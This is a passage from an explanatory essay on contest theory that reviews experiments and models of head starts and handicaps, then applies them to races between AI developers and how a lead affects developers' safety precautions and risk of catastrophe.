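Brox and Goller conclude that the head start matters more when the gap is large. Their estimates fit this for how well the underdog throws, but not for who wins. The favourite's chance of winning falls least in the most lopsided matches, presumably because an underdog who throws slightly better still loses to a much stronger player. Even the throwing pattern is uncertain, since the difference between 0.45 and 0.84 is well within the margin of error.

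Who starts is not random either. Before the match, each player throws one dart at the centre of the board, and whoever lands closer starts. An underdog in good form is more likely to win this shoot-out and to throw well afterwards. Brox and Goller control for past ability, ranking, experience and each player's usual level, but none of these captures form on the day. One dart is a weak measure of form, so the resulting error is probably small, but the effect is also small, and even a small error could matter.

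Throwing first also differs from a fixed bonus because an extra turn is worth more to a player who scores heavily with it. It therefore works partly like a handicap and rewards effort, which could explain why underdogs in darts don't ease off when they throw first.

### The favourite's response

Favourites in darts throw 0.23 points worse when the underdog starts, which is too little to distinguish from no change. They don't seem to relax against weak opponents in the first place. Across all the matches, Brox and Goller find that favourites throw slightly better as the gap in ability widens, while underdogs throw worse. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may throw worse under the pressure of close matches, or may dread losing to a much weaker player. If favourites are already trying hard, giving the underdog a head start can do little to make them try harder.

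In the sudoku contest, the favourites' response depended on their ability. Calsamiglia and colleagues estimate that a favourite who solved nothing in the practice round solved about 9 more puzzles when the underdog had help. The gain shrinks by 1.8 for each practice puzzle solved and disappears at about five. Favourites who solved six in practice, the most any of them managed, did slightly worse when the underdog had help. Most of this pattern comes from the two larger bonuses. The pattern would worry a designer who cares about the highest single effort, because the ablest favourites are the most likely to produce that effort.

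Favourites retreated most clearly in an experiment in Bonn. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) had 240 students compete in two-person all-pay auctions for a prize worth 180 tokens to the favourite and 60 to the underdog. They levelled the contest with bid caps and tie-breaking rules, a combination Szech had analysed in theory. Each student played 20 rounds in each role. The averages below leave out the first ten of each, when the students were still learning.

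| Rule | Underdog's bid: predicted, actual | Favourite's bid: predicted, actual | Total: predicted, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap too high to matter, fair ties | 10, 12.4 | 30, 33.3 | 40, 45.7 |
| Cap of 29, fair ties | 29, 20.2 | 29, 25.2 | 58, 45.4 |
| Cap of 53, fair ties | 10, 17.5 | 30, 35.2 | 40, 52.8 |
| Cap of 53, underdog wins five ties in six | 47, 26.1 | 33.3, 25.7 | 80.3, 51.9 |
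| Cap of 53, underdog wins every tie | 45.2, 31.2 | 23.4, 27.0 | 68.6, 58.2 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in who wins ties. Giving the underdog five ties in six should have made the favourite bid slightly more, because the underdog becomes a serious rival. Instead, the favourite's average bid fell by 9.5 and the underdog's rose by 8.6, so the total barely changed.

Many favourites responded to the less favourable rule by bidding nothing. Given how the other students actually bid, any other bid below the cap would have earned them more on average. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues find that a model in which players think only a few steps ahead explains the bids reasonably well. The students also tended to repeat their own previous bids and to react to their opponents' last ones, whereas in equilibrium each bid should be a fresh random draw.

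The strict cap of 29 had a similar result, raising the underdog's average bid by 7.8 and lowering the favourite's by 8.1. Part of the shortfall arose because the theory predicted that both contestants would always bid exactly 29, so any mistake could only reduce the total. Underdogs bid zero about a fifth of the time.

These averages are less precise than 240 participants and thousands of rounds might suggest, because the students repeatedly competed against others from the same group of eight. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues therefore treat each group as one observation, which gives them only six for each rule.

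### The total

In theory, the auction rule that favoured the underdog in five ties out of six should have doubled total effort compared with no effective cap. Total effort rose only from 45.7 to 51.9, which was not a statistically significant increase. The highest total, 58.2, came from the simpler rule that the underdog wins every tie. That was not significantly higher than 51.9, but it suggests that a rule people understand at once may do at least as well as one that is better in theory.

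Total effort also rose only modestly in the other two contests. Letting the underdog start a darts match raised the two players' average performance by 0.28 points, which was just short of statistical significance even at the lenient 10 per cent level. In the sudoku contest, an average favourite and an average underdog together solved 58.5 puzzles without help and 60.6 with it, before adjusting for ability.

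Help changed who won the sudoku contest much more than it changed how many puzzles the children solved. If every underdog had played every favourite, underdogs would have won 23 per cent of the contests without help and 51 per cent with it. The 51 per cent figure combines four kinds of help, which did not all level the contest. A head start of 20 puzzles put the average underdog well ahead, while a head start of 8 still left them behind. Giving underdogs one extra puzzle for every two they solved came closest to a tie.

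The winners' average performance fell by about 3 per cent, which could be due to chance. After Calsamiglia and colleagues controlled for age, it fell by 6.5 per cent for the younger children and 8.2 per cent for the older ones, and both declines were significant. Helping the underdogs therefore works against a designer who wants the best performers to win, though less than it would have if the underdogs had relaxed. In the version published in 2013, Calsamiglia and colleagues conclude that help caused no significant loss of performance in either group.

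Earlier laboratory work had found that total effort can rise or fall. In *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action*, Schotter and Weigelt (1992) found that removing a rule that disadvantaged one side increased everyone's effort. Adding a rule that favoured contestants with higher costs always benefited those contestants, but its effect on effort depended on how severe their disadvantage was. Calsamiglia and colleagues add that the result also depended on the size of the compensation.

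Schotter and Weigelt assigned participants their costs of effort, so they knew the exact gap and could match the help to it. No school or employer can do this. Participants chose an effort level that had a monetary cost, but they did no actual work. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the incentives and leaves out fatigue and any enjoyment of the task.

There is little field evidence on total effort. According to Brox and Goller, a 2012 study by Jörg Franke found that amateur golfers perform better under handicap rules, which in golf are head starts. The overall improvement does not show whether the stronger or the weaker golfers are responsible. Cotton and co-authors combine a model of competition for college places with a field experiment and find evidence that preferential treatment can increase overall investment in skills.

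Most of the experiments pair one favourite with one underdog, the case in which levelling works best in theory. In their survey, Chowdhury and colleagues caution that levelling may not work with more contestants, a problem that two-person experiments can't detect. Suppose three people in a lottery contest value the prize at 100, 100 and 10. Without handicaps, the weakest stays out and the other two put in 25 each. If the designer gives all three an equal chance of winning, the strong contestants cut their effort to 22.2 each and the weakest adds only 2.2, so total effort falls from 50 to 46.7.

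### Joining the contest

Help can also raise effort in a contest by persuading more people to enter. *Affirmative Action and Retaliation in Experimental Contests* (Fallucchi and Quercia, 2018) studied this with 172 participants in groups of four. Participants completed computer screens by moving sliders to their midpoints. Each group had two favourites, who had to position 4 sliders per screen, and two underdogs, who had to position 8. Each contestant's chance of winning equalled their share of the screens completed by all contestants, as in a lottery contest.

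This experiment helped underdogs by reserving a prize for them, with no bonus or weighting. Some groups competed for a single €10 prize. In others, everyone competed for €8, and only the underdogs could win the remaining €2.

When everyone had to take part, underdogs averaged 12.0 completed screens with or without the reserved prize. Favourites averaged 24.2 with it and 25.4 without it. Participants then chose between the contest and a fixed payment for each screen. The reserved prize raised the share of underdogs who chose the contest from 50 to 90 per cent, while the share of favourites who chose the contest stayed at 83 per cent. Entry rose among both the faster and the slower underdogs.

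Average effort in the contest increased from 70.9 to 91.3 sliders, almost entirely because more people entered. But people who chose the fixed payment also worked, and total effort across both activities did not change significantly. The reserved prize would therefore look like a success to an organiser who counts only competition entries, but an employer who benefits from both kinds of work would have gained little or nothing.

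### Resentment and retaliation

Fallucchi and Quercia also ran a version in which contestants could retaliate. After the task, each contestant had 50 cents to keep or spend on shrinking either prize, and each cent spent cut that prize by two cents. Favourites entered about as often as when nobody could retaliate, but only 69 per cent of underdogs entered, down from 90 per cent.

Only 5 of the 40 people who chose to enter the contest paid to shrink a prize, compared with 13 of 52 in the earlier round, when everybody had to compete. In both rounds, underdogs spent more to shrink the €8 prize than favourites did to shrink the €2 prize. Underdogs therefore seem to have stayed away because of a threat that favourites seldom carried out, although favourites also had less to resent once fewer underdogs entered. The evidence for this deterrent effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect of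 the reserved prize itself. The fall in overall entry is not significant, and the difference is clear only when Fallucchi and Quercia look at underdogs separately and control for ability and attitudes to risk.

Whether people think the help is justified seems to affect how they react. In the sudoku contest, favourites considered large bonuses less fair than small ones, and fixed bonuses less fair than proportional ones, even though the proportional bonuses gave underdogs more points on average. *Perceived Fairness and Consequences of Affirmative Action Policies* (Schildberg-Hörisch, Trieu and Willrodt, 2020) compared quotas for people who had performed poorly because of bad luck, low productivity or a choice to work less. When people considered a quota fairer, they were more willing to compete and retaliated less against the winners. None of the quotas reduced overall efficiency.

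*Justification as a Key Determinant of the Success of Affirmative Action* (Petters and Schröder, 2018) reports an experiment in which quotas lowered the performance of the people they favoured. When that group had not suffered discrimination, quotas also led to more sabotage and less help from others. The fall in performance contrasts with the results for darts and sudokus, perhaps because someone with a reserved place may not have to beat the favourites, whereas someone with a bonus still has to outscore them.

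### What the contestants stood to gain

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the Bonn auctions, 60 tokens were worth €1, so the prize was worth €3 to a favourite and €1 to an underdog, and only 4 of the 40 rounds counted towards each student's pay. The schoolchildren competed for a €7 voucher, and the participants who moved sliders competed for at most €10. None of them worked for more than half an hour at a stretch. People with so little to lose may keep going out of interest or pride when an investor with large sums at risk would withdraw, or they may bid nothing on a whim.

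Darts professionals compete for prize money and ranking, but they too are individuals, and they can't change the rules during a match. None of these experiments or sports studies includes companies or governments, which can reallocate budgets and have years to respond.

People outside the laboratory can also respond to favouritism without changing their effort in the contest. Fallucchi and Quercia cite a 2018 study of rural India by Girard, in which a policy that benefited low-caste people led high-caste villagers to threaten them and keep them off public roads.

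## If the gap is widened instead, whose effort falls?

Widening the gap between a favourite and an underdog lowers total effort in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. A head start for the favourite mainly reduces the favourite's own effort, while a handicap on the underdog reduces the effort of both contestants. In a lottery contest, a small head start doesn't discourage the underdog at all.

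### Designers who want less effort

Economists who study rent-seeking have long seen effort as the problem. *Rent Seeking* (2017) credits Gordon Tullock with recognising that prizes such as political privileges cause a social loss when people use up resources competing for them. That loss is hard to measure because data are scarce and people deny rent-seeking.

A designer who only wanted to minimise effort could give someone the prize without holding a contest. *Political Culture and Discrimination in Contests* (Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, 2010) studies a designer who puts some weight on the contestants' payoffs and the rest on their effort. If the prize is worth 100 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog, the designer of an all-pay auction should level the contest completely if the weight on payoffs is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, the designer should give the favourite the prize.

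In a lottery contest the change is gradual. At a weight of one third, it is best to have no handicap. At 0.4, the underdog's effort should count only 0.4 times as much as the favourite's, which cuts total effort from 33.3 to 20.8. At 3/7 or above, there should again be no contest.

Officials often have to hold a contest anyway. Epstein and colleagues point out that the law may entitle everyone to compete for a public job or contract, but an official can still write the requirements to suit one candidate. They cite a 2007 report in which Israel's State Comptroller described contests tailor-made for particular people.

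Effort is only part of the waste when contestants value the prize differently. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) adds a misallocation loss, which is the chance that the contestant with the lower value wins times the difference in values. Without favouritism, the underdog wins the lottery contest one time in three, so the misallocation loss is a third of 50, or 16.7, and adding the effort of 33.3 gives a total loss of 50. The all-pay auction happens to waste the same amount, with 37.5 in effort and 12.5 in misallocation.

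Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues find that unequal values don't change the largest possible loss once misallocation is counted, although economists usually say that they reduce waste by reducing effort. For example, levelling the all-pay auction with a handicap raises effort to 75 and sends the prize to the wrong contestant half the time, which adds another 25 to the loss. The total is 100, the same as between two equals who both value the prize at 100.

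### Four ways to widen the gap

The table gives the favourite an advantage in four ways. Efforts in the all-pay auction are averages.

| Values 100 and 50 | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's payoff | Effort plus misallocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-pay auction, no favouritism | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 50 |
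| Head start of 25 for the favourite | 6.25 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 81% | 75 | 25 |
| Underdog's effort counts half | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 87.5% | 75 | 25 |
| Lottery contest, no favouritism | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% | 44.4 | 50 |
| Head start of 10 for the favourite | 12.2 | 11.1 | 23.3 | 67% | 54.4 | 40 |
| Underdog's effort counts half | 16 | 8 | 24 | 80% | 64 | 34 |

*Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) works out the equilibrium of a two-person all-pay auction for any head start, any handicap and any pair of values. Konrad had already solved the case where the values are equal and the head start and handicap favor the same player.

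With a head start of 25, the favourite beats any bid below 25 without spending anything. The underdog never bids more than 50, so the favourite can also make certain of winning by spending 25. All the serious competition therefore takes place over a range of 25 units. The contestants keep each other indifferent in the same way as before:

- Each unit of effort must gain the underdog 2 percentage points, which makes 50 over the range, so the favourite bids half the time. It spends 12.5 on average when it bids, or 6.25 overall.
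- Each unit must gain the favourite 1 percentage point, so the underdog bids only a quarter of the time. But its bids now lie between 25 and 50 and average 37.5, which makes 9.4 overall.

The underdog enters half as often as it did without the head start, but it bids half as much again when it does. Its average effort falls by only a quarter, while the favourite's falls by three-quarters. For any head start h up to 50,

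favourite's effort = (50 − h)² / 100, and underdog's effort = (2,500 − h²) / 200.

The first few units of head start mostly reduce the favourite's effort. A head start of 5 lowers the favourite's effort by 4.75 and the underdog's by about 0.1. Each further unit reduces the underdog's effort by more than the favourite's only once the head start exceeds 33.3. With a head start of 50 or more, neither exerts any effort.

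When the underdog's effort counts half, it must spend 2 for each point, so it bids at most 25 points. The favourite spreads its bids evenly between 0 and 25 and spends 12.5 on average. The underdog bids a quarter of the time and spends 25 on average when it does, or 6.25 overall. Both sides' average effort is half what it was.

The two advantages are worth the same to the favourite. Either one lets it guarantee a win by spending 25, so its expected payoff is 75. The total loss is also the same, at 25. But the favourite works twice as hard under the handicap as it does with the head start. With a head start, it still beats small bids when it spends nothing, so it can do that half the time. Under the handicap, it would lose to any bid if it spent nothing.

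In the lottery contest, counting the underdog's effort at half raises the favourite's chance of winning from two-thirds to 80 per cent. Each contestant's effort is proportional to the product of their two chances of winning, which falls from 0.222 to 0.16. The favourite's effort therefore falls to 16 and the underdog's to 8, a cut of 28 per cent for each.

With a head start of 10, the favourite still aims for a score of 22.2, so it exerts only 12.2 units of effort, as Franke and colleagues' general solution confirms. The underdog faces the same score as before, so it has no reason to change its effort. Neither contestant's chance of winning changes. Total effort falls by 30 per cent, but an observer could not detect this from the scores alone.

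The underdog's effort starts to fall only after the favourite's has reached zero, at a head start of 22.2. The underdog's effort then drops from 11.1 to 8.7 at a head start of 30 and 4.7 at 40, and reaches zero at 50. The underdog also stops at 50 in the all-pay auction, but its effort changes differently before that point.

### A relaxing leader and a discouraged laggard

The favourite can account for most of the fall in total effort, which matters to anyone who cares more about one contestant than the other. In the all-pay auction, the favourite accounts for 86 per cent of the fall with a head start of 25, and for two-thirds with the handicap. In the lottery contest with a small head start, it accounts for the whole fall. A designer who wants the underdog to slow down should therefore make the underdog's effort less effective, for instance by restricting its inputs, as export controls on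 chips do. Giving the leader a head start is a poor way to slow the underdog unless it is large enough to end the contest.

The theory's prediction that leaders relax also has the weakest support in field data. Favourites in professional darts, for instance, don't seem to relax against weaker opponents. If other leaders don't either, a small head start might not reduce effort.

Who eases off also depends on how luck affects the result. In the contests that Drugov and Ryvkin study, the contestant with the higher sum of effort and luck wins, and a head start affects both contestants' effort by changing the chance of a close finish. Suppose two equally able contestants compete, the cost of each extra unit of effort rises in proportion to effort, and the difference in their luck follows a normal distribution. A head start of one standard deviation of that difference makes the leader and the laggard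 cut their effort by the same 39 per cent. A head start a tenth as large lowers both efforts by only half a per cent.

In Drugov and Ryvkin's example with evenly spread luck, a handicap that cuts the weight on one contestant's effort lowers that contestant's effort and leaves the other's unchanged.

Yu cautions that treating a head start as an addition to effort requires care when effort can't be observed and the prize depends on noisy performance. A designer may know that one side is ahead without knowing whether its lead works like free points, a more effective technology, or some of each.

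### A favourite who is already held back

All four cases start from a contest without favouritism, in which the favourite is more likely to win. If existing rules hold the favourite back too much, helping it levels the contest and raises effort. Suppose the underdog in the all-pay auction already has a bonus of 75, so total effort is 46.9. Giving the favourite a head start of 25 reduces the underdog's net advantage to 50, the level that maximises total effort, which rises to 87.5. If the underdog has no bonus, the same head start lowers total effort by more than half.

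Handicaps can produce the same reversal. If the underdog's effort is multiplied by four, halving that multiplier raises total effort from 33.3 to 37.5 in the lottery contest and from 37.5 to 75 in the all-pay auction. Whether a new advantage slows a contest can therefore depend on the advantages the contestants already have.

### A third contestant

Handicapping one contestant can lead another to enter. As shown earlier, a third contestant who values the prize at 30 stays out of the lottery contest when there is no favouritism. When the underdog's effort counts half, the third contestant enters and spends 4.8. In response, the underdog nearly drops out, cutting its effort to 1.9, and the favourite spends 18.2 instead of 16. Total effort is 25, slightly more than the 24 that the first two would have spent under the same handicap without the newcomer.

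In an all-pay auction, a second underdog can undo the effect of handicapping the first. If both value the prize at 50 and the handicap applies only to the first, the first stays out and the favourite competes with the second. Total effort is then 37.5, the same as in the two-person contest without a handicap. A head start for the favourite avoids this problem because it works against every rival.

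In the earlier three-person contest that depended mostly on luck, giving the favourite's effort extra weight even raised total effort slightly.

### Prizes and losses that change with the gap

The four cases also hold the prize constant, which is a strong assumption if a secure leader has more reason to make the prize bigger. In the earlier example based on Konrad's model, an incumbent with a head start of 100 invests only 25, because a bigger prize would attract a rival. If its head start grows to 150, it can safely create a prize of 150, and it invests 56. Neither side spends anything on the contest in either case, so the wider gap increases effort only if the incumbent's investment counts as part of the race.

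Sometimes the value of the prize depends on the contestants' effort. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) gives the example of managers competing for a partnership that is worth more the harder they all work. If a wider gap lowered effort in such a contest, it would also make the prize less valuable, which would lower effort further.

Resale also changes the stakes. Suppose the winner can sell the prize to the loser, and they split the gain equally. An underdog that wins can sell the prize for 75. A favourite that wins keeps a prize worth 100, while one that loses can buy it for a gain of 25. Winning is therefore worth 75 more than losing to each of them, so they compete as equals, and total effort in the lottery contest rises from 33.3 to 37.5. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues conclude that resale corrects misallocation but can increase wasted effort.

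A contestant that comes second may also suffer a loss beyond missing the prize, and it can't avoid that loss by staying out. The effect is the same as adding the loss to the value of the prize. With an extra loss of 50 for each contestant, the values of 100 and 50 become 150 and 100.

The all-pay auction then produces 83.3 units of effort without favouritism and 59.4 when the favourite has a head start of 25, a fall of 29 per cent instead of 58. The underdog would now stop competing only if the head start reached 100.

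A constant loss from coming second therefore weakens the result without reversing it. To reverse it, the loss has to grow as the gap widens, for example because a rival with a larger lead could do the loser more harm. We can calculate the required increase in the stakes by adding the advantages in the table to the formulas for unequal values that Mealem and Nitzan set out. If only the underdog's stake changes, it must rise from 50 to between 71 and 82, depending on the case, to restore total effort to its level before the gap widened. If the stake rises further, widening the gap increases total effort.

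### Effort that has nowhere else to go

Contestants in all these models can keep whatever they don't spend. In the Colonel Blotto game that Vu and Loiseau study, by contrast, two sides divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and unspent resources are worthless. One side may have a head start, such as troops already on a battlefield or, in a research contest, technology it already owns. The head start can change where the two sides use their resources, but it gives neither side a reason to use less in total. A laboratory whose staff and equipment have no other use is in much the same position, at least until its owner sets the next budget.

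## Does less racing effort make AI development safer?

Less racing effort makes AI development safer if the leading developer slows down or if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Widening the gap between two developers lets the leader take more care in the oldest formal model of an AI race, but gives the leader a stronger reason to keep racing in a model from September 2026.

Total effort is a poor guide to safety because it counts the leader's effort and the laggard's equally. If the danger comes from the most capable system in existence, a laggard working hard on a weaker one adds no danger until it catches up, but it may add a great deal if it skips its tests and overtakes the leader. Effort can also go into safety instead of speed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how competition creates a tradeoff between the two, since a company that delays a release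 for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Finally, the loser of an ordinary contest loses only its own stake, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm developers that had stopped competing.

### A lead that pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

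A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus a number called enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. In contest theory terms, capability is a head start and racing effort means skipping precautions.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, and its AI would then work about 30 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds 60 per cent of the time and each success is worth 0.5 to the second team, which also makes 0.3. Overtaking gains it nothing. The same comparison gives the general rule:

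leader's safety level = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A lead of 0.1 would mean an 80 per cent chance of disaster, a lead of 0.3 a 40 per cent chance, and a lead of 0.5 no chance. As in the discouragement effect, the leader relaxes because the second team has given up, but here relaxing means taking precautions. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a wide gap.

The safety gain from a larger lead depends on enmity staying constant. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.45 and the second team's enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 as a result, the safety level is still 0.6. The gain also depends on the teams knowing the size of the gap. A team that knows only its own capability can't tell how far ahead it is, so it bases its safety level on that capability alone.

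Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance is often safer. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if both know everything, because two teams that can see they are close will both cut corners. (With low enmity, and capability that matters little, full information can be safer than private information.)

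### A leader that could stop and wait

The teams in that model choose once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would slow AI development without government intervention. Their question came from a proposal that month by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

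Each firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of everything it has developed so far. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. As the firm gets further above the threshold, the risk stays the same or rises.

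Development has no direct cost in this model, so a firm saves nothing by slowing down. The discouragement effect therefore cannot arise, and a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger.

The danger depends only on the firm in front, so a follower can race without increasing the danger, and catching up raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh describe a "pacing" equilibrium in which the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at the threshold's speed. In the alternative "racing" equilibrium, both go at full speed forever.

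Which equilibrium exists depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike. A hazard of 0.9 per period gives a firm that spends a tenth of a period above the threshold roughly a 9 per cent chance of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Racing for one period therefore takes a firm half a unit further than pacing would. If both race, each firm's profits grow by an extra ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per period. If a firm slows down while its rival races on regardless, it gives up ½ × 2 = 1. With a hazard that is constant above the threshold, these two numbers divide the possibilities into three regions:

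| Hazard per period | Equilibrium | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Growth outweighs the danger, even compared with both firms slowing together |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both firms gain if they slow together, but slowing alone doesn't pay |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Slowing pays even against a rival that never will |

At a hazard of 0.9 and the example's discount rate of 3 per period, two firms that start level on the threshold each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, because the outcome also depends on what the other does when they draw level.

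Like slower racing, faster safety research helps. If the threshold rises at 0.6 of full speed instead of 0.5, the upper dividing line drops from 1 to 0.8, so a hazard of 0.9 becomes enough to rule out the racing equilibrium.

A leader far above the threshold keeps racing in all three regions. Its existing systems would stay dangerous throughout a long pause, while it gave up growth and its rival caught up. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold. Raising the hazard to 1.5 extends that distance to 0.11, so even great danger doesn't make firms pause if they are already well past the safety threshold.

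### What a longer lead does to the choice

Fudenberg and Koh map the leader's decision on a diagram. The horizontal axis shows how far the leader's capability is above the safety threshold, and the vertical axis shows its lead over its rival. Racing moves the firms to the right, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold while the lead stays the same. Pausing moves them down and to the left, because the rival and the threshold both catch up. At the same capability, a longer lead can switch the leader from pausing to racing, but they prove in the appendix that it never does the reverse.

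A leader that pauses loses its lead, so it has more to lose when its lead is larger. The table shows payoffs, per unit of the leader's current profit, for a leader exactly at the threshold with a constant hazard of 0.9.

| Lead | Pace and let the rival catch up | Race forever | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Race |
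| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Race |

The switch comes at a lead of about 0.29, which is the capability a firm adds in 0.29 periods of racing. In this middle region, the leader benefits from waiting because its rival will slow down too once they are level. A larger lead delays that benefit. A leader so far ahead that its rival would never catch up gains nothing from the rival slowing down, and at a hazard of 0.9 it races.

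In the other two regions, a leader on the threshold races at low hazards and paces at high ones, however long its lead. So in this model a longer lead never makes the leader more cautious and sometimes makes it less so. Holding the follower back lengthens the lead without moving the frontier, whereas pushing the leader forward also moves the frontier further above the safety threshold.

This model contradicts the earlier one because only the earlier race has a finish line. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead is only useful for finishing first, so a leader can use most of it for safety and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end, and the lead earns money for as long as it lasts. The first model should be more persuasive to people who expect the first sufficiently advanced AI to decide the race, and the second to those who expect ordinary commercial rivalry to continue.

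The two models also have different implications for secrecy. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks a tacit agreement to pace can build up a lead before its rival notices. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, firms keep pacing only if this delay is shorter than about 0.61 periods. Visibility deters cheating here because firms can respond to what they see, whereas the teams in the 2013 model have no chance to respond.

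### When a shared disaster stops mattering

Enough danger makes developers slow down in the third region, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not always do so. Suppose two developers are ready to deploy an AI that works half the time. Deployment costs 10, and success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. Both lose 200 if the AI fails.

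The first developer to deploy expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. The other expects −100, because it suffers the same catastrophe without a chance at the prize. Going first is better by 40, and would be even if the loss from the catastrophe were 2,000. Both developers would prefer that nobody deployed, but the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect either one's decision.

In Tan's model, the possible disaster doesn't affect a developer's choice to wait, because Tan assumes that if one developer waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of failure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits holds back the frontier, so the disaster counts in full in its decision. A gap between developers could encourage caution, because a leader whose rival is far from deploying can wait without anyone taking its place.

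### How much safety a slower race buys

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the link between speed and risk in months and probabilities. In the model, three identical labs start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and try to reach one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

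The labs race to finish first and win a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three start level.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces danger enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. If a common rule bound every lab to the same research share, the labs together would accept a month's delay for any reduction above 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only the third of the hazard that its own work causes, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the prize adds the other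 7.5.

| Three labs unless stated | Computing power in capability research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing for a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |

These figures describe a scenario, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose the 50 per cent research share. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts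 resources towards speed.

In this model, a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would raise the risk at every research share in the calibration. Less racing effort therefore makes development safer only to the extent that someone learns more about safety during the delay.

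More safety work doesn't slow the race either. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs feel safer going fast and raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all that remains. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Measures that address safety work but not speed, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, have this limitation.

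Restraint by one lab also does little to reduce the risk. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the drop the rule would bring if it bound everyone.

Gan assumes identical labs and so doesn't work out what a gap would do, but the payoff formula gives an indication. When the three labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5 per cent by improving its odds of winning the prize. If one lab is a year ahead and nobody has yet changed plans, the gain is 2.1 per cent for the leader and 2.3 per cent for each follower. With a two-year lead, the gains are 1.3 and 1.8 per cent. The discouragement effect is again larger for the leader, but even a two-year lead, which is longer than the whole 18-month race, only about halves the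 leader's incentive.

### A laggard with little to lose

Slowing the leader may achieve little if the laggard responds by taking more risks. Officials who see falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard's risk-taking can't cause a disaster when all capabilities are public, because the leader always wins. Risk-taking by laggards becomes dangerous if they sometimes win by luck.

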